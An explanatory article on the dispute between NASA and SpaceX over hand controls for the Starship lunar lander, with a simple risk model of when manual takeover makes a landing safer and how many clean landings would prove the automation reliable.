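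The auditors were particularly concerned about timing. At a spacecraft's critical design review, engineers show that the detailed design is ready to build. Adding hand controls after that could mean new wiring, displays and software, and repeating many tests. The auditors wrote that if the two sides had not agreed on a solution by the review, the design "may lock in automation as the only available landing method". The alternative was a late redesign, which would delay the landing. They thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for another waiver.

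SpaceX was already behind schedule. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that the company privately told NASA in autumn 2025 that Starship could not make a crewed landing in June 2027. It also reports that the design review had moved to August 2026. In May 2026, three months before the new review date, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* described the disagreement as unresolved.

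SpaceX's reasoning is harder to report. NASA and both lander companies have said little in public about their work, as Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) points out. An engineer could reasonably argue for relying on automation. Starship stands 52 metres tall, with the crew near the top, so nobody aboard could easily see the ground beneath its legs. In the last seconds, a pilot would have little time to notice a fault and take over. The crew might be safer if software flew the lander while they chose the landing spot and decided when to abort.

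Under NASA's definition, choosing from options that the guidance software offers does not count as manual control. If Starship's crew could only pick a landing spot or abort, the lander would therefore need a waiver, even if the arrangement were sensible. The exception for dangerous switches to manual control would not remove that need, because it is part of the requirement on overriding automation, and NASA has a separate requirement for steering.

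NASA also requires landers to be able to abandon a landing and return without help from Earth, and it aims to make this possible throughout the descent. An automatic abort could save a crew from some of the failures that a pilot could, but it would end the landing and need working engines.

The audit also covers Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, Blue Moon. The company had not yet made key decisions about manual control, so Blue Moon may or may not have the same problem. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that in October NASA was still waiting for tests to show which lander was the obvious choice. Having two landers to choose from would make it easier for NASA to insist on hand controls. If only one is ready in 2028, refusing a waiver would mean delaying the landing.

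NASA accepted the recommendation to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons about the landers. It also agreed to update its analyses of how a crew could survive an accident. These commitments left open whether NASA would grant a new waiver.

### What Apollo's crews did, and what Artemis crews will practise

The auditors pointed to Apollo, whose crews used manual control on all six landings. *The Mars Tax*, an opinion article in The Space Review that is very critical of Starship, goes further, saying the crews had to take manual control. But the commanders chose to switch off the automatic landing, though Neil Armstrong had a good reason because there were boulders ahead. The landings show that pilots wanted to land by hand and could do so safely, but nobody knows how many needed to.

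The ground near the Moon's south pole will be harder to land on. It has slopes of up to 20 degrees, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). The auditors worried that Starship could tip over after touching down. A crew could avoid a slope by choosing another spot and letting the autopilot fly there. They would need to steer by hand only if the guidance software failed or would not accept the new spot.

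The crew of Apollo 9 flew a lunar module in Earth orbit in March 1969, before anyone had landed on the Moon. Artemis III, due in 2027, has a similar purpose. But jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won’t fly?* described a plan in mid-2026 under which its astronauts will dock with Starship without going aboard, so they will not be able to try its controls in space. Unless NASA changes the plan or adds a flight, the first people to fly a Starship lander from its cockpit will be the crew about to land on the Moon in it.

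SpaceX also has to land a Starship on the Moon without a crew before it lands one with astronauts. That flight will test the automation, but it cannot show how well a person would fly the ship. The test ship does not have to carry life-support equipment, airlocks or the elevator, so its weight will differ from that of the crewed ship. A lighter ship accelerates more under the same thrust, so engineers will need to correct its measured response to the thrusters for the difference in weight.

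Crews will therefore depend on simulators. In *NASA's Human Landing System*, Creech lists basic training from NASA, specific training from each lander company and joint simulations, and includes "crew-in-the-loop testing" under SpaceX's progress. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, warned in 2025 that Starship's delays might leave too little time, or too few facilities, to train astronauts on its controls, which could increase the chance of losing the crew during the landing. Hand controls would meet the requirement even if the crew had barely practised with them, but they might then do little to protect the crew.

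### When manual control makes a landing safer

Manual control saves some crews and endangers others, so whether NASA should insist on it depends partly on the numbers. A simple model needs five of them:

- p is the chance that the automation fails on a landing in a way that would kill the crew if they could not take over.
- s is the chance that the crew save the ship after such a failure.
- q is the chance that they take over needlessly when the automation is working.
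- h is the chance that a needless takeover kills them.
- m is the risk added by the extra hardware and software.

Without manual control, the risk is simply p. With it, the risk is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)qh + m

The first term is for failures that the crew cannot fix, the second for needless takeovers that end in disaster, and the third for the added equipment. Manual control makes the landing safer when this total is less than p, which is the same as

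p × s > (1 − p) × q × h + m

Nobody has good values for a lunar lander, so we assume that the crew save half of the failing ships (s = 0.5), take over needlessly on one landing in a hundred (q = 0.01) and die in one needless takeover in twenty (h = 0.05). We also assume that the extra equipment causes one disaster in 10,000 landings (m = 0.0001). The table gives the number of crews lost in 10,000 landings for two levels of reliability.

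| Crews lost in 10,000 landings | Automation fails once in 500 landings | Automation fails once in 5,000 landings |
|---|---|---|
| Without manual control | 20 | 2 |
| With it: the rescue fails | 10 | 1 |
| With it: a needless takeover kills the crew | 5 | 5 |
| With it: the extra equipment fails | 1 | 1 |
| Total with manual control | 16 | 7 |

Manual control saves four crews with the less reliable automation but results in five more lost crews with the better automation. The better system leaves few failures for pilots to correct, yet they take over needlessly just as often. On these assumptions, the break-even point is one fatal failure in about 830 landings.

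The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If most failures happen close to the ground and the crew can save only one ship in ten, manual control helps only when the automation fails more than once in about 170 landings. The rate of needless takeovers matters just as much. In Marquez and Ramirez's lunar simulator, pilots who rarely encountered faults falsely reported a fault in 12 per cent of the fault-free autopilot runs. If every false report led to a takeover, with the other values unchanged, the break-even point would be one failure in about 80 landings. That is probably too pessimistic, because the pilots only had to report a fault, and a real crew would usually check again before taking over.

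Better protection against mistakes lowers the automation failure rate at which manual control becomes worthwhile. If the ship tolerates most errors, so that only one needless takeover in 200 is fatal, manual control helps as long as the automation fails more than once in about 3,300 landings. NASA's requirement that a ship survive a mistaken action can therefore greatly affect whether manual controls are worth having.

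The rules for using the controls matter too. On Apollo and the Shuttle, the commander routinely took over for touchdown, so q is close to 1 in the model. With automation that fails once in 500 landings, routine hand-flying would be worthwhile only if it killed fewer than one crew in about 1,100 landings. Crews who take over only after a clear failure can accept a much higher risk each time they do, but they get less practice on real landings.

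These risks are small compared with the total NASA will accept. Spaceflight Now gives the agency's threshold for the first two landings as one lost crew in 40 for the lunar part of the mission and one in 30 for the whole flight. It compares these with odds of one in 10 for Apollo and an actual record of one in 70 for the Shuttle. The lunar threshold equals 250 crews lost in 10,000 landings, so the four crews that manual control saves in the table are less than 2 per cent of it. If the automation failed once in 100 landings, manual control would save about 44 crews, or nearly 18 per cent. The dispute over Starship therefore matters very little if its automation is as good as SpaceX presumably hopes, though it would matter a lot if the automation were mediocre.

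### How many clean landings would settle it

SpaceX could try to show that its automation is too reliable to need a pilot. Flight experience alone would take a very long time to prove this. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n landings in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n clean landings, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in 5,000, they would need 15,000 clean landings, which would take 7,500 years at two landings a year. To show that it is below the break-even point of one in 830, they would still need about 2,500, which would take nearly 1,250 years.

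Even the best existing record falls short. Falcon 9 boosters have landed successfully 658 times, though not in an unbroken run. An unbroken run of that length would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 220. Crew Dragon's 12 crewed missions, counted as 12 flights without failure, would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. (The 3/n rule gives a slightly higher and less accurate limit for so few flights.) At the same level of confidence, one successful uncrewed Starship landing would rule out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

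Besides flying the ship, engineers can test each part separately and run many thousands of simulated landings. But a simulator leaves out whatever its builders do not understand, as with Starliner's thrusters, so a lander could succeed in all 15,000 simulated landings and still fail in the real one. For this reason, NASA does not consider a calculated probability enough to show that a ship is safe.

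The same shortage of data affects the case for pilots. To measure how often a crew can save a lander, engineers would have to see its automation fail many times. But they can measure needless takeovers fairly cheaply by putting crews through hundreds of simulated landings with few or no faults and counting how often the crews take control.

NASA has to decide before it has these figures. In the model, a planner who is unsure how reliable the automation is can average the possible failure rates, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 90% chance that Starship's automation fails once in 5,000 landings, and a 10% chance that it contains an undiscovered flaw and fails once in 50. The average is about one in 460, high enough that manual control would make the landing safer, even though the planner thinks it will probably prove unnecessary. Fifty landings without a failure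 would cut the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 4%, and with the other assumptions unchanged, the planner would then do better to leave out the manual controls.
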